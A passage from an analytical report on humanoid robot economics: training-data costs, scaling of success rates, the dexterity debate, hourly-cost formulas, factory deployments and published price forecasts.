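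Development costs also vary, because companies choose how much to spend. According to State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids*, investors put about $3 billion into humanoids in 2025, up from $1.4 billion in 2024. That is almost $190,000 for each of the roughly 16,000 humanoids built that year, about 21 times Unitree's average cost of making one. Some of the money pays for hardware and factories, and much of it is for future work, but buyers will eventually have to cover it for investors to get their money back.

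A software company can spread its costs over robots that other firms build. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened its models to outside customers, who upload recordings from their own robots, adapt a model to their task and run it over the internet (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). Dream Labs offers a model for two-armed robots from $3 an hour (*Zero-Shot to New Robots*, 2026). At that price, the software for a robot working 16 hours a day, 300 days a year would cost $14,400 a year, more than the $13,500 price of a Unitree G1.

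The quality of the software matters more than its price. A $4,900 robot that breaks one cup in ten would still be a bad dishwasher if the robot's price fell to $500.

### From camera images to movement

Many current robots use a vision-language-action model. Xiaomi Robotics (2026), in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, describes one with about 5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It works in a loop:

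1. The cameras take pictures, and the user gives an instruction, such as "put the shoes away".
2. A vision-language model, the kind of AI that can answer questions about a photo, turns the pictures and words into a long list of numbers.
3. A smaller network combines these with the robot's current position. It starts from a random movement and corrects it in five steps, which gives a short sequence of target positions for the grippers.
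4. The robot carries out the movement, and the loop starts again with new pictures.

World-action models start from an AI video generator. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a version that first predicts what the scene will look like and then computes the movements that would produce it.

Both kinds learn mainly by imitation. Potter (2026) explains in *How to Train Your Robot* that a training example pairs what the cameras saw at one moment with what a skilled person did next. The model predicts the next movement, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to bring the prediction closer to what the person did. Developers usually pre-train a model on a large, varied dataset, then fine-tune it on a small number of examples from one robot or task. Some also let the robot practise and learn from its own successes and failures.

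### What an hour of training data costs

Developers of language models could start with text already on the internet. No comparable stock of robot recordings exists, so somebody has to make them.

In teleoperation, a person controls a robot at a distance while a computer records the robot's cameras and joints. The recordings match the robot's abilities exactly, but the method is slow. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) reports that two people teleoperating a robot produced about 14 minutes of recordings and 38 completed examples per person-hour. One person filming their own hands produced about 45 minutes of recordings per person-hour and finished each task faster, completing 214 examples. In *Zetta-RSR* (2026), two operators needed 64 person-hours to record 24 hours of demonstrations.

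People can also demonstrate tasks without a robot, using handheld grippers with cameras attached. *AoE* (2026), a paper on collecting video, puts the equipment for one person at $300 to $800, compared with more than $50,000 for teleoperation. Xiaomi used such grippers to collect over 100,000 hours of data.

Simulation can generate training data without a human operator. In *PyRUA-DataFarm*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave an AI coding agent a request and one short recording of a robot in the target scene. The agent rebuilt the scene in a simulator and wrote a program that performs the task there. A video model then made the simulated footage look real, and separate checks rejected faulty examples. Setup cost $26 per task, and each further example cost $0.80.

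| Source of data | Cost of one hour of recordings |
|---|---|
| Teleoperation, North America | $290 for labour alone |
| Teleoperation, China | $117 |
| Zhang and colleagues' simulation | $107 |

On five two-armed tabletop tasks, robots trained only on simulated data succeeded in 93 of 100 trials, compared with 84 for robots trained on the same number of teleoperated examples. With a new tablecloth and coloured lighting, the scores were 87 and 46. This is a small sample of tasks, and the method works only where a simulator can reproduce the physics. But its costs are mostly for computing and AI usage, so they can fall without anyone building more robots.

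Published cost assumptions vary widely. *SUN* (2026) compares its own method with teleoperation at $7.25 an hour, a fortieth of the North American figure above, and counts only the time spent recording.

A well-funded company could afford even the high estimates. Half a million hours would cost about $59 million at the Chinese price and $145 million at the North American one, or 2% to 5% of what investors put into humanoids in 2025. Useful data costs more than these averages because developers discard much of what they collect. Ma and colleagues kept 50,000 of the 104,000 hours of human video they started with.

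Robots could supply training data while they work, but few are useful enough to be put to work. Dream Labs points out that self-driving cars avoided this problem because people bought and drove the cars long before the cars could drive themselves.

### How success grows with data

Xiaomi Robotics ran one of the clearest experiments on how training data limits what robots can do. It pre-trained versions of the same model on different amounts of gripper data, up to about 20,000 hours, and then gave every version the same further training on robot recordings. The robots attempted four household jobs, such as storing shoes and tidying a sofa, in places and with objects that were not in the training data.

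| Hours of gripper data | Success rate | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 74% |
| 2,500 | 53% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 31% |
| 20,000 | 75% | 25% |

Enlarging the model helped less than adding data. With all 20,000 hours of data, doubling the model from 5 to 10 billion parameters raised the success rate from 75% to 79%.

Human video also helps, but more slowly. Ma and colleagues pre-trained models on 100 to 50,000 hours of video filmed from the wearer's viewpoint, then showed each model 50 demonstrations of each of 50 simulated tabletop tasks, all in a plain scene. The video made almost no difference when they tested the models in that scene, where every model succeeded 87% to 89% of the time. When they changed the background, lighting and table height and added clutter, success was 8% without video, 22% with 100 hours, 32% with 5,000 and 43% with 50,000. On 20 real-robot tasks without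 task-specific training, adding 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data raised success from 20.0% to 30.5%.

The variety of training data matters as well as the number of hours. Ma and colleagues compared small sets of video that covered 2,288 tasks with sets of the same length that covered as few as 62. Both series ended with the same 5,000-hour collection, but performance rose more steeply in the narrow series, so the small narrow sets had done worse than the small varied ones. Robot recordings are often narrow too. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that they are so similar to one another that much of a dataset behaves like repeated data.

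Other teams have found the same upward trend. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports that success rates rose steadily as real-world training data increased from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, across 25 tasks and three kinds of robot. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) reports gains with each increase in human video, up to 7,831 hours. In *Motus2* (2026), a robot with dexterous hands attempted five tasks, including screwing in a light bulb, 20 times each. It never succeeded when trained without human video, succeeded 51% of the time when trained with it, and reached 84% with additional robot data.

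Robots still succeed far less often in unfamiliar conditions than an employer would accept. *Models Matter* (Voigt and Haddadin, 2026) gives 56% as the publicly reported success rate of leading models on household tasks in unseen homes. On RoboDojo, a simulated test of more than 40 varied tasks, Xiaomi's model succeeded 14% of the time in July 2026, and one of Ma and colleagues' models had the same success rate in November.

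### Long runs without help

Robots do much better on a simple task they have practised. *GEN-1* (Generalist, 2026) describes a model that the company pre-trained on more than 500,000 hours of data from devices worn by people, with no robot data. About one hour of robot data per task was then enough to fine-tune it.

| Task | No pre-training | Previous model (GEN-0) | GEN-1 | Longest published run without help |
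|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% | Over 200 |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% | Over 200 |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% | Over 100 |

The same model also packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row. Companies choose which runs to publish, so long runs are weaker evidence of average performance than success rates are. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time has a 13% chance of completing 200 attempts without a failure, so a company could record such a run after several tries. The same robot would have almost no chance of completing 1,800, so block packing must be much more reliable than 99%. A robot would need a success rate of about 99.96% to have a 50% chance of completing 1,800 attempts in a row.

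GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, so at a 99% success rate, a robot folding boxes continuously would fail about once every 20 minutes. Whether that is good enough depends on how often the robot can recover by itself and what it costs to have a person nearby.

In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported a model that can copy a task after one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training. It succeeded 59% of the time on ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or a zip, and 83% of the time after five minutes of data per task. Learning from so little data would greatly reduce the cost of setting up a robot for a new job, if the success rate can be raised afterwards as it was for GEN-1.

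### The dispute over dexterity

In March 2025, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said humanoid robots would become useful within a few years, according to Scientific American. That September, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum, wrote that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

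Brooks (2025), in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, argues that companies are spending huge sums on the wrong kind of data. People rely on touch when they handle things, and a video of a hand doesn't record what the hand feels. Teleoperation often has the same gap because, as Potter notes, the operator usually can't feel the object either. Robot hardware also lags behind the human body. McKinsey reports that robot actuators respond more slowly than muscle and produce much less force for their size. It also reports that many joints in robotic hands are linked, so they move far less independently than those in a human hand.

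An experiment by Ma and colleagues partly supports Brooks's view of video. They pre-trained two models on the same footage of people. One predicted only the video, and the other also predicted the people's hand movements for half of the footage. In simulated scenes with random clutter and lighting, the first succeeded 4% of the time and the second 16%. The robot learned very little from video alone, but adding hand positions, which are much easier to collect than touch data, was enough for a large gain.

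Voigt and Haddadin provide the sceptics' strongest experimental evidence. For two years they tested robot arms on 22 tasks that involve pushing a plug, key or connector into a tight opening, with gaps from just under a millimetre down to a few micrometres. Whether the part goes in depends on friction and pressure, which cameras cannot detect. Arms that learned by trial and error with little built-in knowledge of physics succeeded about 6% of the time, and some broke the parts. The best trial-and-error method succeeded 46% of the time. A method that started with a model of the arm, the contact forces and the stages of an insertion succeeded on all 22 tasks after less than an hour of practice on each.

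That result weakens the case for scaling less than it first appears to, because the arms that failed had learned each task from scratch. The experiment did not test a model with hundreds of thousands of hours of pre-training, and Voigt and Haddadin themselves accept that a system might learn the missing knowledge. The successful arms had no special touch sensors, which suggests that some precise work depends more on good force control than on artificial skin, although these arms had to be given the hole's location in advance.

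Optimists can point to how quickly results have improved. Generalist raised its average success rate on three tasks that require careful handling from 64% to 99% in five months. Ted Xiao, who worked on Google DeepMind's robot models, called learning from one demonstration a "holy grail" of the field and said that GEN-1.5 reminded him of first using GPT-3, according to Wallstreetcn's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*. Robots also benefit from progress elsewhere in AI. Xiaomi built its model on an existing vision-language model, Ma and colleagues built theirs on a video generator, and Zhang and colleagues used a coding agent to do the operator's job.

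Generalist's results do not settle the argument about touch, because its data came from devices worn on the body rather than ordinary video. Its tasks also tolerate errors of several millimetres, and the company says some tasks it tried did not reach 99%. Voigt and Haddadin found no public report of a large pre-trained model that reliably inserts parts with gaps under a millimetre.

Robots already pack, sort and fold well after brief training, so the evidence favours the optimists on those tasks. It favours the sceptics on tight assembly and on work in unfamiliar homes. Brooks's ten years looks too long for packing, sorting and folding. A forecaster should therefore expect robots to become useful one kind of job at a time, not to become dexterous at everything on a single date.

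### Can an experience curve forecast robot skill?

The failure rates in Xiaomi's experiment look like an experience curve. Between 2,500 and 20,000 hours, the failure rate fell from 47% to 25% over three doublings, or about 19% per doubling. Extrapolating from only the results at 2,500 and 10,000 hours would have correctly predicted the failure rate at 20,000 hours.

The same calculation gives very different rates for other experiments.

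| Experiment | Hours of data | Fall in failure rate per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi, real robots in unseen places | 2,500 to 20,000 | 19% |
| Ma and colleagues, simulation with new backgrounds | 100 to 50,000 | 7% |
| Ma and colleagues, simulation with new backgrounds, lighting, clutter and table height | 100 to 50,000 | 3.5% |
| Ma and colleagues, 20 tasks on real robots | 14,600 to 60,500 | 7% |

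The rate at which robots improve with more training data depends on the kind of data, the test and the training the model receives afterwards, so forecasters can't apply the rate from one experiment to another. Many studies don't measure how often robots succeed at tasks. *HumanScale* (2026) found a regular relationship between hours of human video and the error in predicted movements, and *RoboJEPA* (2026) plots prediction error against computing power. A smaller error usually means a better robot, but neither curve shows how often the robot will fail.

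The choice of formula matters even more. Ma and colleagues fitted their results with a formula in which each tenfold increase in data adds the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Xiaomi's results fit that formula about as well as they fit a constant percentage fall in failures. The two disagree wildly about the future:

| Formula fitted to Xiaomi's results | Success at 100,000 hours | Hours needed for 99% success |
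|---|---|---|
| Same gain in percentage points with each doubling | 92% | About 200,000 |
| Same percentage fall in failures with each doubling | 85% | About 800 million |

The first formula must eventually fail, because it predicts success rates above 100%. The second may be too pessimistic, since it leaves out fine-tuning, which raised GEN-1's success rate to 99% on simple tasks with far less data. Repeating Xiaomi's test with a model trained on its full 100,000 hours would help show which formula is more accurate, though reliably distinguishing an 85% success rate from 92% would take several hundred trials.

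Better designs also shift the whole curve. Ma and colleagues had their model predict the future scene before choosing a movement, and they changed how it represented positions. With the same 100 hours of video, success in the hardest simulated scenes rose from 8% to 22%. With the earlier design, ten times as much data added only about 10 percentage points. Because data and designs improve together, a curve drawn through successive models overstates how much of the gain came from data. Nordhaus identified the same problem in production costs.

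A forecaster also has to predict how fast the data will grow. Generalist's collection grew from about 270,000 hours in November 2025 to over 500,000 in April 2026. If it kept doubling every six months, it would reach 800 million hours in a little over five years. At 45 minutes of recording per hour of work, collecting that much would take more than 500,000 people a full year.

Robots at work could collect this data much faster. A million robots working 4,800 hours a year would record 800 million hours in two months, but much of that would show the same tasks in the same places, so it would teach a model less than varied data would. *Teach and Grow* (2026) notes that existing scaling laws mostly leave out this kind of learning, in which a robot keeps gaining skills after it starts work. A million robots is almost 50 times the number of humanoids built by the end of 2025, and most humanoids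 still go to entertainment, research and data collection. The hardware forecasts in earlier sections assume that production will keep doubling, but it will do so beyond these early markets only if the software makes the robots worth buying.

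## The cost of an hour of useful work

An employer considering a robot will compare its cost with a wage. To do that, the employer has to convert the purchase price into the cost of a human-equivalent hour, which is the robot time needed to do what a person does in one hour.

### The formula

The cost of a human-equivalent hour is:

cost = ((P + I) / H + M + E + W / n) / s

P is the purchase price, I is the cost of installation, and H is the number of hours the robot works before its owner scraps it. M and E are the hourly costs of maintenance and electricity. W is the hourly cost of a technician who looks after n robots, so each robot's share is W/n. The robot's speed, s, is the acceptable work it finishes in an hour divided by what a person finishes in an hour.

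Suppose a robot costs $25,000 and works 5,000 hours a year for three years. Its purchase price is $1.67 per hour over those 15,000 hours. If the robot works half as fast as a person, it takes two hours to do an hour of human work, so the purchase price per human-equivalent hour is $3.33. One technician at $40 an hour for every ten robots adds $4 per robot hour, or $8 per human-equivalent hour. The total is $11.33 per human-equivalent hour.

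Electricity and repairs add less to the hourly cost than the purchase price does. A Figure 03 draws about 460 watts, which costs 9 cents an hour at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. Repairs that cost 10% of the purchase price each year would add 50 cents an hour. For a robot working at half human speed, the two together add about $1.20 per human-equivalent hour. Installation could add much more, at $6.67 if it cost twice as much as the robot, as it typically does for industrial arms.

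### Speed and supervision

The table changes one thing at a time in the $11.33 example, which leaves out electricity, repairs and installation.

| Change | Cost per human-equivalent hour | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | $11.33 | |
| Half the price | $9.67 | −15% |
| Twice the working life | $9.67 | −15% |
| 20 robots per technician | $7.33 | −35% |
| Same speed as a person | $5.67 | −50% |
| Quarter of a person's speed | $22.67 | +100% |
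| 1,000 hours of work a year | $24.67 | +118% |
| One technician per robot | $83.33 | +635% |

Speed has such a large effect because it divides every other cost. The robot's price accounts for only 29% of the total, so even if the robot were free, a human-equivalent hour would cost $8. In the earlier component forecast, halving the price of a $25,000 humanoid took about six doublings of cumulative production, from 21,000 robots to about 1.3 million. Halving the price would save this buyer $1.67 an hour, less than the $1.85 saved by giving each technician 13 robots instead of ten.

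The number of robots a technician can handle depends mostly on how often they fail. The box-folding robot fails about once every 20 minutes. If a technician takes two minutes to fix each failure, the robot needs six minutes of attention an hour, so one technician can look after ten. If it succeeded 99.9% of the time instead of 99%, one technician could in theory look after 100, which would save $7.20 per human-equivalent hour. In practice the number would be lower, because robots sometimes fail at the same time and some have to wait.

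The last row of the table is for a robot that needs a remote operator all the time. Edwards (2026) argues in *Humanoids won’t scale on factory floors until costs drop* that people should step in only when a robot meets something unusual, so that one person can supervise 50 or more. That would cut the cost of supervision in the example from $8 to $1.60. Edwards co-founded Plus One Robotics, which sells parcel-handling systems that work this way.

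Published estimates of robots' hourly cost often make little allowance for speed and supervision. *Near-zero cost labor*, by Seba, Dorr and Libby, estimates that humanoids would cost $2 to $10 an hour from about 2025. It divides a lifetime cost of $40,000 to $200,000 per robot, including running costs and financing, by about 20,000 working hours over three years. It assumes that running costs will be very low from the start. But if each robot needed a tenth of the time of a technician who costs $40 an hour, that would cost $80,000 over those hours, twice the low end of the estimated lifetime cost. The estimate also treats a robot hour as equal to a human hour. If a robot worked at a quarter of human speed, the same lifetime costs would give $8 to $40 for the work a person does in an hour.

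The research firm IDTechEx estimates in EMSNow's *Humanoid Robots Show Clearer ROI, but Commercial Success Depends on Effective Output* that humanoids could cost less than $5 an hour by about 2030 in industrial settings with heavy use, but it warns that an hour of a robot's work is not equivalent to an hour of a person's. It puts the payback period in the United States in 2026 at about 6 months with heavy use and 15 months with medium use.

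### BMW

Figure's humanoids at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, have one of the most detailed public records. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the Figure 02 spent 11 months there, ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding. Each cycle involved three parts and had to take no more than 84 seconds. The totals imply about 30,000 cycles, or one every 150 seconds on average. The robot may have spent part of that time waiting for the next car, so it may have worked faster than this average.

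Figure aimed to load correctly in more than 99% of cycles in each shift and to need no human intervention, but it gives no results for either target in its account. Figure says the forearm failed most often, but doesn't give a failure rate or a repair cost.

BMW confirms part of this. Torka writes in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* that the robot supported the production of more than 30,000 cars over ten months, but gives no figures for speed, running time or cost. Outside checks matter because Figure has overstated its work before. In February 2025 its chief executive, Brett Adcock, said that a "fleet" of its robots was already performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that a Figure robot had only practised outside production hours until some time in March, when a single robot began doing one limited chore during production.

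The Figure 02 worked far fewer hours than most forecasts assume. Figure says it worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, which would come to about 2,600 hours a year, compared with the 7,000 that Seba and colleagues assume. Figure began retiring the Figure 02 once its successor was out. If one $25,000 robot had worked all 1,250 hours before retirement, its price alone would have come to $20 an hour. Rapid improvement in robots therefore raises the hourly cost for early buyers, because it shortens the useful life of the machines they already own.

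The Figure 03 now picks parts out of containers at BMW's Spartanburg plant and places them in a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. Ulrich Wieland, the plant's head of logistics, told reporters in June 2026 that the robots were "still slower than humans" but "advancing fast," according to The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026). He gave no numbers. BMW is also testing two humanoids in Leipzig, according to DW.

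### GXO

The logistics company GXO uses Digit, a humanoid robot made by Agility Robotics, to lift plastic totes from mobile robots onto a conveyor at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia. GXO signed its multi-year contract in June 2024, after a pilot in late 2023. GXO says Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes there, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). A person moving one tote every 15 seconds would need about 417 hours, or about ten working weeks, to move 100,000. GXO's total doesn't include the hours the robots worked, so it doesn't show how fast they were.

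Agility reports more than 65,000 operating hours across all its sites (Quartz, 2026), but that total does not show how much of the time the robots were doing paid work. Agility's revenue suggests that it was a small part. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an investment blog's reading of Agility's stock market filing, reports revenue of $174,362 for the first half of 2026, no robot sales, and three robots at Agility's flagship customer. Even if those three robots had earned all of the revenue, each would have brought in only about $58,000 in six months.

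Agility's largest order, from a related party, is for 1,000 robots at $300 million. That comes to $300,000 per robot, although the price may include services. Over 15,000 hours, a $300,000 robot costs $20 an hour, or $40 per human-equivalent hour if it works at half human speed, excluding supervision.

GXO plans to use Digit at two more American warehouses from early 2027 (EconoTimes, *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027*, 2026). It has also agreed with another humanoid maker, Apptronik, to deploy up to 1,000 robots over four years if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026). GXO's decision to order more after three years of experience is better evidence that the robots are useful than totals reported by a maker. It is weaker evidence about cost, because GXO may be paying partly to learn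 how to use humanoids before they become cheap.

### Factory trials in China

Chinese companies publish more figures about speed, and the figures vary widely. Aitu, which makes sewing equipment, is testing robots that separate pieces of fabric and load them into sewing machines. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that the robots succeed 97% of the time with a single fabric and product, and that Aitu expects a robot to pay for itself in about 18 months. A month earlier, Aitu's chief executive, Zhang Hanwen, put the robot's efficiency at 20% to 30% of a worker's, according to 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026).

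The 18-month payback is hard to reconcile with that speed unless the robot is very cheap or works very long days. Suppose a garment worker costs $15,000 a year and works eight hours a day. A robot that works at 25% of the worker's speed for 20 hours a day produces about 63% as much, which is worth about $14,000 over 18 months. If it runs only eight hours a day, its work is worth about $5,600. The combined cost of the robot, its installation and its supervision would have to be less than the value of its work.

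The G2, made by PIABOT Robotics, did much better on a narrower job. On a line that makes seat-belt parts, it tapped holes in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 seconds for a worker, so at its fastest it produced about 40% more per hour. In another trial it completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. These are the company's own figures from selected trials, and Xinhua gives no average over weeks of production.

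Long-run averages matter because robots are often out of action. 潮新闻 reports that humanoids training at a Zeekr car plant went back to the laboratory for adjustment before returning to the factory. When its reporter asked several companies to see their robots at work, the most common reason for refusal was that the robots were back in the lab. A robot that spends one month of every quarter in the lab works a third fewer hours, which raises its purchase price per hour worked by 50%.

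### An assembly study with measured human times

The most careful comparison with workers uses robot arms rather than humanoids. Besides their plug and key experiments, Voigt and Haddadin set up single arms to do four complete jobs for German manufacturers. Skilled workers did each job five times, and their times were within 8% of the estimates from a standard method for predicting how long manual work takes.

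| Job | Worker | Robot arm | Robot's speed | Length of the robot's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper for a bottling line | 65 s | 260 s | 25% | 50 runs, about 3.6 hours |
| Electronic module with springs | 20 s | 75 s | 27% | 50 runs, about 1 hour |
| Control cabinet | 80 s | 350 s | 23% | 50 runs, about 4.9 hours |
| Test of hydraulic couplings | 5 s | 15 s | 33% | 100 runs, about 25 minutes |

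The arms completed nearly every run without help. One step in the electronic module failed, and only once. Voigt and Haddadin estimate that one system costs $60,000, half of it for the arm, gripper and controller and the rest for mounting, safety paperwork and setup. Over 20,000 hours that comes to $3 an hour, or $12 per human-equivalent hour at 25% of a worker's speed. At that speed, an arm running 24 hours a day would do about 75% as much as a worker does in an eight-hour shift.

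They assumed the arms would run around the clock, but their longest test lasted under five hours. Fifty runs without a failure are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, at which the bottling-line gripper would fail nearly once an hour. Their $12 estimate leaves out supervision and repairs. One $40-an-hour technician for every ten arms would add $16 per human-equivalent hour, bringing the total to $28 before repairs. Supervision costs twice as much here as in the $25,000 example because these arms are half as fast.

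The arms also had an easier task than a humanoid would have. Fixtures held the parts in known positions, and an engineer taught each arm between 6 and 172 positions by hand, which took up to eight hours for one product. A factory that often changes its products would have to pay for this teaching again each time.

### Homes and pavements

Figure tested its humanoids in 30 unfamiliar homes and published the results in September 2026. The robots completed 56% of their attempts at tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). Only a complete task counted as a success. Salvador's summary does not include how long the robots took or how often a person had to step in.

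A $20,000 robot that lasts three years costs about $18 a day. Suppose it attempts ten chores a day that would each take a person ten minutes, and its owner spends one minute checking each result. If it succeeds 56% of the time and a failed attempt leaves the chore no worse than before, it saves about 46 minutes a day, at a cost of $24 per hour saved. With a 99% success rate, it would save 89 minutes a day, at $12 per hour. Raising the success rate from 56% to 99% would therefore reduce the cost per hour saved about as much as halving the robot's price. The cost would be much higher if the robot broke things.

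Accidents can cost more than the work is worth. In *CostNav*, Kim, Seong and colleagues (2025) simulated a small delivery robot on busy pavements with seven navigation programs. All seven lost money on the average delivery. The most successful program delivered the food on time and intact in 70% of runs, but a person had to rescue the robot in 20%. It lost $28.40 per run, and the expected cost of injuring pedestrians was $14.38. Kim and colleagues adapted the injury costs from vehicle-crash data, so the exact amounts are uncertain. But a general-purpose robot that works near people will also need insurance, which would be another running cost in the hourly formula.

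### Wages in rich and middle-income countries

Voigt and Haddadin's estimate of $12 an hour was 20% to 39% of an assembly worker's wage in every high-wage country they examined, which implies wages of about $31 to $60 an hour. It was also below the minimum wage in Germany and Switzerland. In China and Mexico, the arm came close to breaking even with a worker. If supervision raised the cost to $28 an hour, the arm would still be cheaper than an assembly worker in the high-wage countries, but by less than 10% in the one with the lowest wages.

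Supervision costs less where wages are low, while robots cost about the same everywhere, apart from tariffs and import bans. The table applies this to the $25,000 robot at half a person's speed, using round figures for hourly labour costs.

| | Rich country | Middle-income country |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | $30 | $6 |
| Technician | $40 | $8 |
| Robot's price per human-equivalent hour | $3.33 | $3.33 |
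| Supervision per human-equivalent hour | $8.00 | $1.60 |
| Total | $11.33 | $4.93 |
| Total as a share of the worker's cost | 38% | 82% |
| Effect of halving the robot's price | −15% | −34% |
| Lowest speed at which the robot breaks even | 19% | 41% |

Falling hardware prices therefore matter about twice as much in middle-income countries as in rich ones, where even a slow robot can compete with human wages if it needs little supervision. Experience curves are thus more useful for forecasting when robots will spread in Mexican or Chinese factories than in German ones, where speed and supervision matter more.

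Wages are also an imperfect benchmark when employers can't fill vacancies. Aitu's general manager told Xinhua that far more garment workers retire or leave each year than robots replace. A robot that costs more than a worker may still be worth buying for a factory with an empty workstation, because the alternative is lost production.

### Specialised machines

Employers can also automate a job without a general-purpose robot. Ben Armstrong, who runs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, told The New York Times that humanoids are "a million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem" when the job is simple, such as sorting parts. At Hyundai's factory in Georgia, flat wheeled robots slide under finished cars and carry them to testing, while in most factories people drive them there. General Motors is trying robots with arms and hands but no legs, and its chief product officer, Sterling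 Anderson, doubts that legs are much use in a car factory.

Specialised machines are often faster as well. Edwards puts the best humanoid demonstrations of parcel sorting at about 1,000 picks an hour and specialised machines at 1,300 to nearly 3,000. Edwards's company sells specialised machines, but the humanoid is 23% slower than even the lowest figure for them.

The price of a humanoid matters a great deal here. Suppose a sorting machine makes 2,000 picks an hour, as many as two humanoids, and that the machine and each humanoid last 15,000 working hours and need a tenth of the time of a technician who costs $40 an hour. If humanoids cost $300,000 each, the sorting machine is cheaper overall as long as its price is below $660,000. If they cost $25,000 each, its price must be below $110,000.

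Humanoids do better when there isn't enough of one job to keep a specialised machine busy. If parcels arrive for only a third of those hours, and the humanoids do other work the rest of the time, the limit for the sorting machine drops from $110,000 to about $37,000. Humanoids have this advantage only if they can switch between jobs without expensive setup. Figure 02 did a single job at BMW, as did Digit at GXO.

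## Published forecasts of humanoid prices

A humanoid's ability to compete with a specialised machine depends heavily on its price. Forecasters expect humanoid prices to fall a long way, but they disagree about how far and how soon. They use three methods.

Some forecasts apply a single experience curve to the whole robot. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, uses a learning rate of 20%, as in solar power. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, cite Todd and extend the calculation to much larger production. The think tank RethinkX, which published Seba and colleagues' hourly estimate, also expects robots to follow an experience curve, but its *How much will robots cost in the future?* (2026) gives no learning rate.

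Other forecasts add up the cost of the parts. Bank of America's analysts do this for a robot built in China, most recently in Bank of America Institute's *Physical AI, part 2* (2026). IDTechEx's *Humanoid Robots 2026-2036* and Roland Berger's study also use component costs. Goldman Sachs used a bill of materials in 2024. 凤凰网 reports the bank's latest price forecast, from August 2026.

The third method is analogy. Roland Berger models the market partly on how supply chains grew in other industries. According to OODA Loop's *World to host 3 billion humanoid robots by 2060*, Bank of America points to Chinese electric-car parts, whose falling cost helped sales. Morgan Stanley, whose forecast is in *Humanoids* (2025), compares the market with smartphones. These analogies mostly concern how many robots people will buy. Only Todd uses an analogy to forecast a price, by comparing a robot's weight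 with a car's.

| Forecaster | What the figure covers | Start | End | Method | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Todd, by 2025 | Production cost | $100,000 | $10,000 after 1,000-fold growth, eventually $1,000–2,000 (no year) | Experience curve, then a car's weight | No robots to sell |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025 | Production cost | $100,000 | About $2,500 after 100,000-fold growth (no year) | Experience curve | No robots to sell |
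| RethinkX, June 2026 | Purchase price | Under $20,000 to hundreds of thousands | Far below $10,000 once robots build robots (no year) | Experience curve | Promotes its own theory of disruption |
| Bank of America Institute, March 2026 | Parts, built in China | $35,000 (2025) | Under $17,000 (2030) | Sum of parts | Investment bank |
| IDTechEx, 2026 | Average selling price | $114,700 (2024) | $37,000 (2030) | Component costs and interviews | Sells the full report |
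| Roland Berger, 2026 | Price, full-size | Not given | $20,000–30,000 (2035) | Sum of parts, interviews, analogy | Advises manufacturers |
| Roland Berger, 2026 | Price, entry-level | Not given | $8,000–10,000 (2035) | Sum of parts, interviews, analogy | Advises manufacturers |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | Average price | $41,800 (2025) | $21,300 (2035) | Sum of parts in its 2024 report | Investment bank |
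| Morgan Stanley, May 2025 | Price in rich countries | $200,000 (2024) | $50,000 (2050) | Better technology and larger volumes; smartphone analogy | Investment bank |

Goldman discloses that it does business, or seeks to, with companies its analysts cover. These ties don't clearly bias its price forecasts up or down, because a high price makes the future market look larger and a low one makes rapid adoption look more plausible. Todd, MacAskill and Moorhouse write about how quickly AI could transform industry, and cheap robots strengthen the case for a fast transformation.

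### Two experience-curve calculations

Todd starts with a humanoid that costs $100,000 to make and an industry that makes perhaps 10,000 a year. Published learning rates range from 5% to 40%, and Todd picks 20% as a reasonable middle value. If production grows 1,000-fold, it doubles about ten times:

$100,000 × 0.8¹⁰ = $10,700

Todd rounds this to $10,000, roughly what a car costs to make. Since a humanoid needs about a tenth of a car's materials, Todd suggests it could eventually cost $1,000, or $2,000 if the parts for fine movement remain hard to make.

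MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that factories have already built 100,000 humanoids and that this total grows 100,000-fold, which takes log₂(100,000), or 16.6, doublings:

0.8^16.6 = 0.025

The cost falls by 97.5%. Applied to the $100,000 that they give as the cost of the best current humanoids, this leaves about $2,500.

The figure of 100,000 for past production is too high. If output doubled every six months, as Denain and Rivière estimate, factories had built about 5,000 humanoids by the end of 2024 and 21,000 by the end of 2025. The financial site 中金在线 puts total shipments as of 2024 at under 2,000.

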